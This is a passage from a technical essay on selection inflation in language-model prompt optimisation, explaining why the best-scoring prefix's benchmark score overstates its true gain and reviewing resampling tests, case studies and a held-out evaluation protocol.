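A table of marks by item and prefix is enough to work this out. If two equally accurate prefixes get different marks on a fraction d of the n items, the variance of the gap between their scores is d/n. It also equals 2s²(1 − ρ), so

s√(1 − ρ) = √(d/(2n)).

If the results of any two prefixes differ on 6% of 1,000 items, as in the earlier paired comparison, the error specific to each prefix is √(0.06/2,000), or 0.55 points, instead of 1.57, and ρ is 0.88. The inflation falls from 2.4 to 0.8 points for 10 candidates and from 3.9 to 1.4 for 100. A hundred such prefixes inflate the top score about as much as three independent ones would. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) similarly estimates the equivalent number at 1.5 to 3.5 for real pools of over 100 prompts.

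Candidates that change more answers produce more inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewriting an instruction changed the marks on roughly 3% to 20% of items. If the marks for two candidates typically differ on 20% of items, the inflation for 100 candidates is back up to 2.5 points.

### Noise from sampling and judging

Prediction noise, the variation between runs of the same prefix, is independent for each candidate, so it doesn't cancel when candidates are compared. Suppose a model's result is certain on 80% of 1,000 items and a coin toss on the other 20%. Two runs of the same prefix will then disagree on about 10% of the items, and this noise gives each run's score a standard error of 0.7 points. Running this one prefix 100 times and reporting the best run would give a score that is, on average, 1.8 points too high. If each of the 100 scores were the mean of five runs, the best would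 be 0.8 points too high.

For right-or-wrong marks from a single run, √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes this noise, and sampling lowers the correlation between candidates. But an s calculated from answers averaged over many runs is too small for a search that runs each candidate once. Zhang and colleagues define a prefix's true mark on an item as its average over all such randomness, so a lucky run counts as error.

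A noisy judge has the same effect. If a judge gives the wrong mark to a random 5% of answers, prefixes that truly differ on 6% of items will appear to differ on 14%, and the inflation for 100 candidates rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points. Mistakes that affect every candidate equally, such as a wrong answer in the key, mostly cancel out. A judge's consistent bias toward long answers is a separate problem, because it will persist on new items.

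### When some candidates really are better

So far we have assumed that no candidate is truly better than another. If the candidates differ in true accuracy, a high score partly reflects quality, and the inflation is smaller. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report simulations in which the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

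To see by how much, let τ² be the variance of true accuracy among the candidates, and σ² the variance of each candidate's own error, which is s²(1 − ρ). The share of the variance in scores that is real is

h = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If both are roughly normal, the best estimate of the winner's true accuracy is

mean score + h × (winner's score − mean score),

where the mean is over all the candidates. This is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the advantage of selected parents their offspring will inherit. The expected inflation is (1 − h) × c(N) × √(τ² + σ²), which goes back to c(N) × σ when the candidates are all equally good.

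For example, 100 prefixes average 57% on 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best scores 62%. If their errors are independent, σ is 1.57 points. The variance of the scores is 4.0, of which 2.45 is noise and 1.55 is real, so h is 0.39. The winner's 5-point lead should then shrink to 1.9 points on fresh items, for an expected accuracy of about 59%. If the candidates share most of their errors, so that σ is only 0.55 points, then h is 0.92 and 4.6 points of the lead should remain. Telling these cases apart requires the item-by-item marks, because the overall scores are the same in both.

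Hu and Tang tested the formula by having the open language models Qwen rewrite their own instructions. They scored every candidate on 600 items, using some to pick the best of each batch of four and the rest to check that choice. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this share was off by an average of 6 percentage points.

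Its main fault was giving the scores too much weight when some rewrites were disastrous. A few terrible candidates increase the spread in true accuracy, and therefore h, without making the good candidates easier to tell apart. Leaving them out before calculating h should reduce the problem.

### One prefix for a suite or one for each task

With a suite of ten tasks, a developer can pick either the prefix with the best average over the suite or the best prefix for each task. Suppose again that there are 10 equally good, independent candidates, each with an accuracy of 57%, and 1,000 items per task.

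The suite average covers 10,000 items, so its standard error is 1.57/√10, or 0.50 points. Choosing one prefix for the whole suite inflates the average by 1.54 × 0.50, or about 0.8 points. Choosing a separate prefix for each task inflates each of the ten scores, and therefore their average, by 1.54 × 1.57, or 2.4 points. Averaging over tasks normally cancels luck, because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another, but separate choices select for good luck on every task.

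Choosing a prefix for each task inflates the score more than choosing one for the whole suite, because the developer reports the best of many more combinations. With ten prefixes, there are 10 possible results if one prefix is used for the whole suite, but 10¹⁰ if a prefix is chosen separately for each of ten tasks. With 100 candidate prefixes, the reported score is too high by 1.2 points when one is chosen for the suite and by 3.9 points when one is chosen for each task.

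Gao and colleagues used a different address for nearly every task, so choosing the addresses by trial and error would have inflated their average score. Suppose that they had tried three addresses per task and kept the one that scored best, that none improved accuracy, and that any two disagreed on 6% of items. The average would still have risen by 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.5 points, which is as large as the whole gain they measured.

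### Why adaptive search is worse than a fixed list

All of this assumes that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw any scores. Adaptive searches such as OPRO, EvoPrompt and GEPA use earlier scores to generate new candidates, and their error can grow much faster.

For a fixed list of k prefixes, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k exp(−2ε²n),

as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show by adding up a standard bound for each prefix. With 1,000 items and 100 prefixes, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the truth with at least 95% probability. With 10,000 prefixes the figure is 8.0. The error grows only as √(log k/n), so a long list costs little more than a short one.

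An adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose the next prefix, so it could reach far more prefixes than the k it tries. On 1,000 items a score can take 1,001 values, and each could lead to a different second prefix. Two scores could lead to about a million different third prefixes. A guarantee has to cover every prefix the search might have reached, and their number grows exponentially with k. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to k, so the error can grow roughly as √(k/n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) develop this argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by counting the bits of information that earlier results reveal about the items.

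Blum and Hardt show that the error can really grow this fast. Imagine a competition to predict hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant who knows nothing about them submits k random lists of answers and gets a score for each. The contestant keeps the lists that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote, item by item. With 1,000 labels, the lists that survive are right on only 51.3% of them on average. But these small advantages all point towards the same hidden labels, while the mistakes are scattered, so the vote strengthens the advantages. The expected scores are roughly:

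| Random lists tried | Best single list | Majority vote of the above-average lists | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

Only the last submission, the vote, depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough.

Dwork and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary research. They generated 10,000 rows of training data and 10,000 held-out rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label set by coin toss. An imaginary analyst kept the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then built a simple classifier from the 500 of these columns with the strongest correlations in training. Its accuracy on the held-out rows was over 63%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on coin tosses.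 A column that passes the check is, on average, only about 1.5 standard errors better than chance on those rows, but combining 500 such columns is enough to reach 63%. Cross-validation and bootstrapping wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same rows to choose the columns and to test the classifier.

A person who builds a system prompt by keeping each sentence that raised the score does something similar, as does a program that builds a token string one position at a time. But a prompt made from ten lucky sentences doesn't make the model take a vote among ten sets of answers. When Yang and colleagues tried a sentence that merged two good instructions, it scored far below both. The √(k/n) rate is therefore a worst case for prefix search.

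Reusing the items also limits how much each gain is overestimated. A new prefix has to beat the leading prefix's score, including any part of it that is due to luck. Hu and Tang found that when a loop with 16 selection items replaced a prefix it had selected earlier, the measured gain was 5.2 points too high on average, whereas their formula for fresh items predicted 9.7. These errors still accumulate, because each one further inflates the leading prefix's score.

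The theoretical rates compare as follows:

| How the search gets its scores | Error grows as | Increase from 100 to 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, exact scores | √(log k/n) | 1.4 times |
| Adaptive search, exact scores | √(k/n) | 10 times |
| Adaptive search, best known protected scores | k^(1/4)/√n | 3.2 times |

The last rate comes from *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) and leaves out logarithmic factors. It applies when there are at least as many items as tries and a program adds carefully chosen noise to the scores before the searcher sees them. Adaptive searches can in principle do nearly as well as fixed lists. An earlier paper by Dwork's team, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), shows that the number of items needed can grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of tries, rather than in proportion to the number of tries. But the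 methods that achieve this take impractically long to run. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep its answers accurate for many more than n² adaptive tries.

### A chance baseline from the score table

For a fixed list, nobody has to estimate ρ or assume normal errors. The chance baseline is the gain that the best of N candidates would show on average if none were better than the starting prompt. A table of marks, with a row for each item and a column for each prompt, is enough to compute it:

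1. Calculate each candidate's observed gain over the starting prompt.
2. Draw n items at random from the table, with replacement, and use the same draw for every prompt.
3. Calculate each candidate's gain on the drawn items and subtract its observed gain.
4. Record the largest of the N results.
5. Repeat a few thousand times.

The average of the recorded numbers is the chance baseline, and the share at least as large as the best observed gain is a p-value.

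Suppose three candidates have observed gains of +1.9, +0.4 and −1.2 points, and in one draw their gains are +1.1, +1.5 and −0.9. Subtracting the observed gains leaves −0.8, +1.1 and +0.3, and the largest of these, 1.1, is the number to record. The subtraction removes any real advantage a candidate has and leaves only its luck in the draw. Using the same items for every prompt keeps the prompts' errors as strongly correlated as in the real table.

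The economist Halbert White invented this test for people who try many forecasting models or trading rules on the same price history. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the problem to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half of the recipients that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who got the correct prediction. After several rounds, the remaining recipients have seen only correct predictions. White's version resamples runs of consecutive days because each day's prices depend on the previous day's. Benchmark items have no such order, so the test can resample them individually. If the items come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, it should resample whole groups.

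Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied the test to prompts from several optimisers, together with some one-line edits of the starting prompt. Their measure was accuracy on whichever group of items a prompt handled worst, averaged over the two possible labels. They drew 4,000 samples and needed no new answers from the model. The gains, in percentage points, were:

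| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments, by identity mentioned) | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI (contradictions, by genre) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity (by language) | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, 36 useless prompts would usually have produced a larger gain than the one observed. The MultiNLI gain is hard to explain by luck. The multilingual gain is above its baseline, but one at least as large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The baselines are high because each group holds only part of the items and the worst group can change from draw to draw. For accuracy on the whole test, the baselines were about a third as large. The best CivilComments gain by that measure was 0.7 points, still slightly below its baseline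 of 0.8.

The Reality Check can miss real gains. To be safe, it assumes every candidate is as good as the starting prompt, so adding hopeless prefixes to the table raises the baseline. Erratic prefixes produce most of the large recorded numbers, which can hide another prefix's small but steady gain. A later version by the economist Peter Hansen first divides each gain by its standard error. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes an open-source statistics app that includes both versions.

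The test shows whether the best gain is larger than luck would produce, but not how much of the gain is due to luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that amount with a different kind of resampling. They draw 268 tasks from a benchmark of 500, find the winner on that sample, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all 500. They average this difference over 5,000 samples and multiply by √(268/500), because a full benchmark is less noisy than a sample. Full-size samples would work less well, because the method would then count lucky gaps between equally good models as real.

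SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, had 173 entries, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. If all the entries were equally good and had independent errors, c(N) × s would be about 4.9 points. The resampling estimate is lower, at 0.9 points, because it accounts for shared errors and real differences between the entries. It uses the published marks as they stand, so it doesn't cover luck in generating or judging the answers.

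Both methods need a column for every candidate anyone tried, including the discarded ones. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that modern searches often make it impossible to know how many candidates were tried. A table with only the ten best of 200 prefixes gives a baseline for ten candidates instead of 200. The count is also too low if the developer took phrases from other people's results on the benchmark, because the table leaves out the candidates those people discarded.

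For an adaptive search, even a complete table gives a baseline that is too low. Later candidates exist because earlier ones did well on these particular items, and resampling the items doesn't show which candidates the search would have written if the first scores had been different. Hu and Tang saw this when they ran GEPA and applied their formula to its recorded marks. Where the reported gains were far too high, the actual error was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted.

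## How large the inflation is in practice

Measured gaps between the winning prefix's score on the selection items and its score on new items range from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Much of that variation comes from the number of selection items. The rest depends on how much the candidates differ and on whether the search uses only scores or the items themselves.

### Two early measurements

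In 2020, GPT-3 popularized "few-shot learning", in which the model sees a handful of worked examples in its prompt and gets no further training. Perez, Kiela and Cho objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that earlier researchers showed the model only a few examples but used many more to choose the wording around them.

They tested prompt selection without the extra examples. Their main benchmark was LAMA, which asks for facts such as Dante's birthplace and covers 41 kinds of fact. For each kind, they had up to 16 prompts, 12 on average, and five labelled examples for choosing among them. One method they used, cross-validation, hides one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. Across nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, the prompts chosen using five examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than those with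 the best held-out accuracy. The chosen prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

The 5 to 7 points measure how much extra labelled data helps in choosing a prompt, not selection inflation, though they probably include some. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked each best prompt and reported its accuracy using the same test items, about 120 per kind of fact. If 12 prompts were equally good and any two got different marks on 20% of 120 items, the top score would be 4.7 points too high. Averaging over 41 kinds of fact wouldn't remove this, because the best prompt was picked separately for each. The prompts actually differed a lot in quality, so the inflation must have been smaller than 4.7 points, but the best prompts' true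 advantage was presumably still smaller than 5 to 7 points.

Yang and colleagues ran OPRO on Big-Bench Hard with at most 50 items per task and no validation set, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. The formula for a fixed list predicts gaps of about this size. For 1,600 equally good candidates, c(N) is about 3.4, so the winner's score on 50 items is 8 points too high if any two candidates get different marks on 6% of items, and 15 if they differ on 20%. The gap could be much smaller on GSM8K, where the search used about 260 items. For example, the instruction "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% in training and 76.3% on the test.

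### Why a hundred similar prompts can still add 8.8 points

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (August 2026) measures the inflation on three text-classification tasks with two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. It tabulates right and wrong answers for pools of 105 to 111 prompts, then samples repeatedly from the table to find how far the top score among N prompts on m items exceeds that prompt's accuracy on fresh data. The inflation grew with N and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items on Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

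This seems to conflict with the same study's estimate, mentioned earlier, that each pool behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. On 100 items, a score's standard error is at most 5 points, and the best score among 3.5 independent prompts would on average be about 0.94 standard errors too high, or at most about 4.7 points.

The likely explanation is that "independent prompts" doesn't mean the same thing in the two calculations. One of the study's estimates is a participation ratio, which measures how many independent patterns account for the variation in the prompts' marks. If K prompts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the ratio is

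K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ²).

Item difficulty is the strongest pattern in the scores. It largely determines the ratio, but because it raises or lowers every prompt's score together, it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. That depends on the smaller remaining differences, which are specific to each prompt.

For 105 prompts, a ratio of 3.5 corresponds to ρ = 0.53. The formula for correlated candidates then gives

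c(100) × 5 × √(1 − 0.53) ≈ 8.6 points,

which is very close to the measured 8.8. Such a pool has 3.5 independent patterns but inflates the top score as much as about 15 independent prompts would. So a low participation ratio doesn't make trying 100 prompts as harmless as trying three.

The study's other estimate, calculated backwards from the observed inflation, agrees with the participation ratio. It could be 3.5 only if its unit of error were about 9 points instead of 5. The spread of scores across the pool might be that large, since it includes real differences between prompts, but this part of the explanation is a guess.

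Prompts that a language model wrote in the style of APE were the least diverse, with 0.02 to 0.04 effective prompts for each actual one. Hand-written and paraphrased prompts had 0.14 to 0.24. This comparison favours small groups, because even a group of identical prompts counts as one effective prompt.

The study also includes a real run of EvoPrompt. On all three tasks, the run's inflation fell within the 90% prediction band obtained by drawing the same numbers of prompts and items from the table. In that run, at least, adaptive search caused little more inflation than choosing from a fixed list of the same length.

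### How much of a gain survives

Developers usually care more about the selected prompt's gain over the starting prompt than about its score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. In the 17 runs that ended with a new prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items.

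The shortfall came mostly from the seven runs outside MMLU. The ten runs on MMLU subjects gained an average of 2.9 points in validation and 2.6 on the test. The other seven, which covered hearsay law, competition maths, privacy and following instructions, gained an average of 15.0 points in validation and 8.9 on the test.

Choosing between three prompts on 25 items is enough to produce a shortfall of that size. In those seven runs, the new prompt changed the result on 23% to 35% of test items. If three equally good prompts differ on 25% of 25 items, the best score is on average 6.0 points too high, and the actual shortfall was 6.1. The match is partly luck, because two of the seven runs kept the last prompt instead of the best one, and from the second round GPT-5 also read validation items that had flipped between right and wrong.

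One prompt for deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the test, the number of correct answers rose from 35 to 36 out of 49, because the prompt corrected seven wrong answers but introduced six new errors. Mitra and Mahmud ran the hearsay task ten more times with GPT-4o-mini, always continuing from the same first rewrite. Average validation accuracy rose, but average test accuracy fell by more than 5 points.

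Lumer and colleagues likewise saw a smaller gain on held-out tasks than on the 24 tasks used for selection. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), search scores only weakly predicted test scores. Across 34 model-benchmark pairs, the median correlation between the two scores among the leading prompts from each search was 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 21 pairs. On 40 items not used in the search, the selected prompt beat the average of these leading prompts by a median of 1.7 points.

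The correlation would probably be higher with more items and a wider range of prompts. The searches scored prompts on at most about 30 items, and the comparison mostly leaves out the weak prompts that are easiest to tell apart. Selection did find somewhat better prompts, but much of the ranking among the top prompts was noise.

### A tie on 24 items

A small development set can also fail to separate a helpful prompt from a harmful one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a GEPA-style search to rewrite the prompts of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a given text supports a claim. One agent acts as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. Two of the searches differed in which agent's prompt they rewrote first:

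| Version | 24 development items | 120 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Sceptic first | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Domain expert first | 66.7% | 50.8% |

Both rewritten versions got 16 of the 24 development items right, one more than the starting prompts. On new items, the two versions scored 8.3 points apart, and the domain-expert version did worse than the starting prompts. Their tie on the development items was weak evidence that they were equally good, because a score of 16 out of 24 has a standard error of 9.6 points.

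All three versions scored lower on the held-out items. The starting prompts' score fell by 9.2 points even though no search had selected them, so the development items were probably easier. The fall in a winner's score therefore reflects selection inflation alone only if both sets are equally hard. Comparing the winner's gain over the starting prompts on each set removes most of this problem.

Ji compared seven alternatives on the 120 held-out items, so those items also became a selection set. The sceptic-first version gained the most, 5.8 points, by fixing seven items and breaking none. Its p-value is 0.016 alone, but about 0.11 after correcting for seven alternatives. Repeat runs of the starting prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. In a replication on a second panel of 120 examples, the gain was 5.0 points (p = 0.03). This is better evidence than the original comparison, because Ji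 presumably already knew which version to test.

### When the optimiser reads the test items

Mitra and Mahmud also measured the effect of giving the optimiser the test items. On the hearsay task, the model started with 44 of 64 test items right (68.8%). After two rounds with the test items hidden from the optimiser, it got 47 right (73.4%). When the optimiser received the same items as feedback, the model got 61 right (95.3%).

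This single experiment used an early version of the optimiser, with 30 training items and 64 test items, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a difference of 14 items is too large for ordinary selection among a few prompts to explain. A single long prompt can contain a lot of information about the questions and their answers.

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) describes a theoretical extreme. If someone can choose, without limit, both the prompt and which k of n stored items to score, the reported error can fall to zero while the true error approaches 1 − 2k/n. If they score 50 of 1,000 items, the true error can approach 90%. Dropping a few "bad" items after seeing which ones a favoured prefix gets wrong is a mild version of the same thing.

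### The best of 36 finished prompts

Even if an optimiser never sees the test set during its search, researchers reintroduce selection when they compare several finished prompts on that test set and report the best. For example, in November 2026 Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts on a CivilComments test set of 3,584 comments. Optimisers including APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA had produced 25 of the prompts. The other 11 were the one-line edits, which changed only how readily the model, Gemma 3 12B, should call a comment toxic.

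The largest worst-group gain, 1.9 points, was below its chance baseline of 2.7, but the prompts did change the model's behavior. Marchenko and Somov also measured accuracy on toxic and harmless comments separately and took the lower of the two. By this measure, 14 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt and 17 were significantly worse. Some prompts made the model more likely to call a comment toxic and others made it less likely, which traded missed abuse against false alarms. When both kinds of comment counted equally, no prompt significantly improved accuracy on the whole test, and five significantly reduced it.

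On MultiNLI, the largest worst-group gain was well above its chance baseline, and 15 of the 33 prompts were also significantly better than the starting prompt on the whole test. Comparing dozens of prompts therefore doesn't make every gain suspect.

A worst-group score adds a second selection to the choice of the best prompt, because it uses only the lowest-scoring group for each prompt. This second selection was unstable on CivilComments, where the identity group with the lowest accuracy for a typical prompt was still the lowest in fewer than half of the resamples.

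Marchenko and Somov then split the MultiNLI items into random groups, without changing the items or the model's answers. With all the items in one group, 17 of the 22 optimiser prompts showed significant gains. With ten random groups, typically none did, because each group was too small to detect the gains.

The worst-group score can also hide a gain. In the multilingual toxicity test, Amharic had the lowest accuracy with the starting prompt. A GEPA prompt raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a change within the noise, and became the worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

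On the same benchmark, Marchenko and Somov tested whether 12 optimiser runs had discarded prompts better than the ones they returned. Each run had between 5 and 17 candidates. The candidate with the highest test score beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average. When they chose the candidate on half of the test items and scored it on the other half, its average advantage was −0.1 points, so the apparent loss of 2.1 points was selection inflation.

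### Gains that belong to one model

A prompt can do well on new items and still fail on another model. Marchenko and Somov found four optimiser prompts that significantly helped Gemma with the group it had originally handled worst. They ran the same prompts, unchanged, on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows, with an asterisk for significant results:

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
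|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, run 43, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, run 42, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, run 43, MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, run 42, MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of Gemma's four gains carried over to the other two models. With the starting prompt, those models were about as accurate as Gemma and mostly struggled with the same groups, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the failure. For every prompt, Gemma's gain was significantly larger than the effect on each of the other models, by 3.8 to 9.8 points.

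Three of the eight effects on other models were significant losses, which selection inflation alone would not explain. If the prompts had scored well on Gemma only by chance, their effects elsewhere should have been close to zero. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. For example, an instruction that corrects one model's tendency to miss abuse can cause false alarms in a model without that tendency.

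Four prompts on two yes-or-no tasks are a small sample, and prompts for other kinds of work may transfer better. Transfer is cheap to check, since running the relevant prompts on another model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. Anyone who moves a chosen prefix to a new model has good reason to repeat the test, even if the original gain held up on fresh items.

### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

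Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for many years, which ought to have inflated the scores badly. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took new images from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could.

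Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. Despite the size of these drops, the pattern across models suggests a cause other than overfitting. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old tests, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall the most, but it tended to fall less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

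Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new images, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ImageNet ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, then bases the final ranking on a part they haven't been able to tune against. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

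Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer a partial explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also very similar to one another. Choosing the best of many similar models inflates the top score less than choosing among models that make independent mistakes, and the same applies to similar prefixes.

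The size of the test set matters at least as much. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could score 257,397 models on it, all fixed in advance, and still have a 95% chance that every model's score was within 1 percentage point of its true accuracy. That figure doesn't allow for similarity between models, which raises the number about fourfold.

### When the same holds for prefixes

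Prefixes on one model can be at least as similar as the ImageNet models, but most prefix searches use far fewer items. Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good and that any two get different marks on 15% of items, as the ImageNet models did. The top score is then too high by the following amounts:

| Items used for selection | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.9 |
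| 24 | 14.0 |

The ImageNet models also differed far more in quality than candidate prefixes usually do. Their accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so sampling error could change the ranking only among models with similar accuracy. Two sensible prefixes may differ by a percentage point or less, in which case sampling error can easily determine which one scores higher.

The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore most relevant when a search that uses only the scores chooses from a short list of plausible prefixes, each scored on thousands of items. Even then, whether the inflation matters depends on the size of the claimed gain. Suppose a developer tries ten web addresses on a suite of 10,000 items and picks the one with the highest overall score. If the addresses are equally good and any two get different marks on 6% of items, the winner's score will be about 0.3 points too high on average.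 That would hardly matter for a gain of 5 points, but it is more than half the 0.5-point gain that Gao and colleagues measured for their invented addresses.

This reassuring evidence doesn't cover searches on a few dozen items, or optimisers whose input includes the items later used for the reported score. It also doesn't cover a change of model, since Recht and colleagues tested the same trained classifiers on new images.

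Their result also supports the classifiers' ranking more than the published scores, which overstated accuracy on newly collected images by more than 10 points. Someone choosing a classifier could still rely on the old ranking. For prefixes, even the ranking can be unreliable, as shown by Ji's tie on 24 items and the median correlation of 0.20 in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*

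## Choosing on some items and reporting on others

A report on a prefix search can make three different claims, and each needs its own estimate:

- This particular prefix raises accuracy by X points. To estimate X, fix the prefix, then score it and the starting prompt on held-out items.
- This search procedure raises accuracy by X points on average. That takes several complete searches, with different items and random seeds, because one search yields only one winner.
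- Some prefix gets this model to X%. One prefix with a reliable held-out score of X% is enough to prove this. No search can prove that X% is the most the model can do, since a better prefix may exist that nobody tried.

The winner's score on the selection set doesn't establish any of these.

### Why evaluators search before comparing models

Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that this misleads companies, because they will tune the prompt to whichever model they choose. They ranked five models on eight datasets, before and after an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions for each model. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It averaged 0.23, so about six pairs in ten kept their order. On GSM8K,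 an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a closed commercial model in first place.

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimiser only once per model. The models were already good at OpenBookQA, so the optimiser helped little there, yet tau was −0.11. When models have nearly equal scores, small changes can easily reorder them.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested four models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework. Prompts that asked the model to reason before answering raised accuracy by 4 points on average. When each model got its best-scoring prompt, two models changed places on three of the benchmarks:

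| Benchmark | HELM's prompt | Best of five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | o3 Mini 77.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% | Claude 80.6%, o3 Mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 84.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini 34.0%, Claude 21.0% | Claude 35.3%, o3 Mini 34.7% |

Aali and colleagues call a model's best score its ceiling. Their optimisers never saw the test items, but the ceiling is the highest of five test scores, so the final choice of prompt used the test items. Each of these benchmarks has 1,000 items. If five prompts were equally good and any two got different marks on 15% of items, the highest score would be 1.0 points too high on average. That is more than Claude's 0.6-point lead on MedCalc-Bench, though far less than GPT-4o's lead on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's ceiling came from a plain,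 unoptimised prompt, and all three reasoning prompts scored below HELM's prompt.

The study also gives little reason to search for prompts. A generic instruction to reason first raised the average score from 64.9% to 68.5%, and the optimisers raised it to 68.6%. HELM could have corrected nearly all of the understatement by choosing a better fixed prompt in advance.

Searching separately for each model creates a new problem, because developers may search harder for their own. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, use "prompt hacking" to mean choosing the best prompt strategy after seeing the results, and "prompt nerfing" to mean putting too little work into a rival's prompts. They accept that a single shared prompt isn't necessarily fair either, and ask researchers to tune their own method and its rivals a similar amount.

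Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of unequal effort on a comparison between two systems with the same true accuracy, tested on the same 500 items. They reported the best of 50 candidates for one system and the best of 3 for the other. The system with 50 candidates scored higher 94% of the time.

Searching for a prefix is reasonable when the final product will use a tuned prompt. But the search only finds a promising prefix, and measuring how well it performs requires items that were not used in the search.

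### A three-way split

The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Divide the items at random into training, selection and held-out sets, keeping related items together.
2. Search using only the training and selection sets.
3. Fix the winner, along with the model version and sampling settings.
4. Run the winner and the starting prompt on the held-out items once, and compare them item by item.

This supports the claim about a particular prefix. It requires only two extra runs of the model, but it leaves fewer items for the search.

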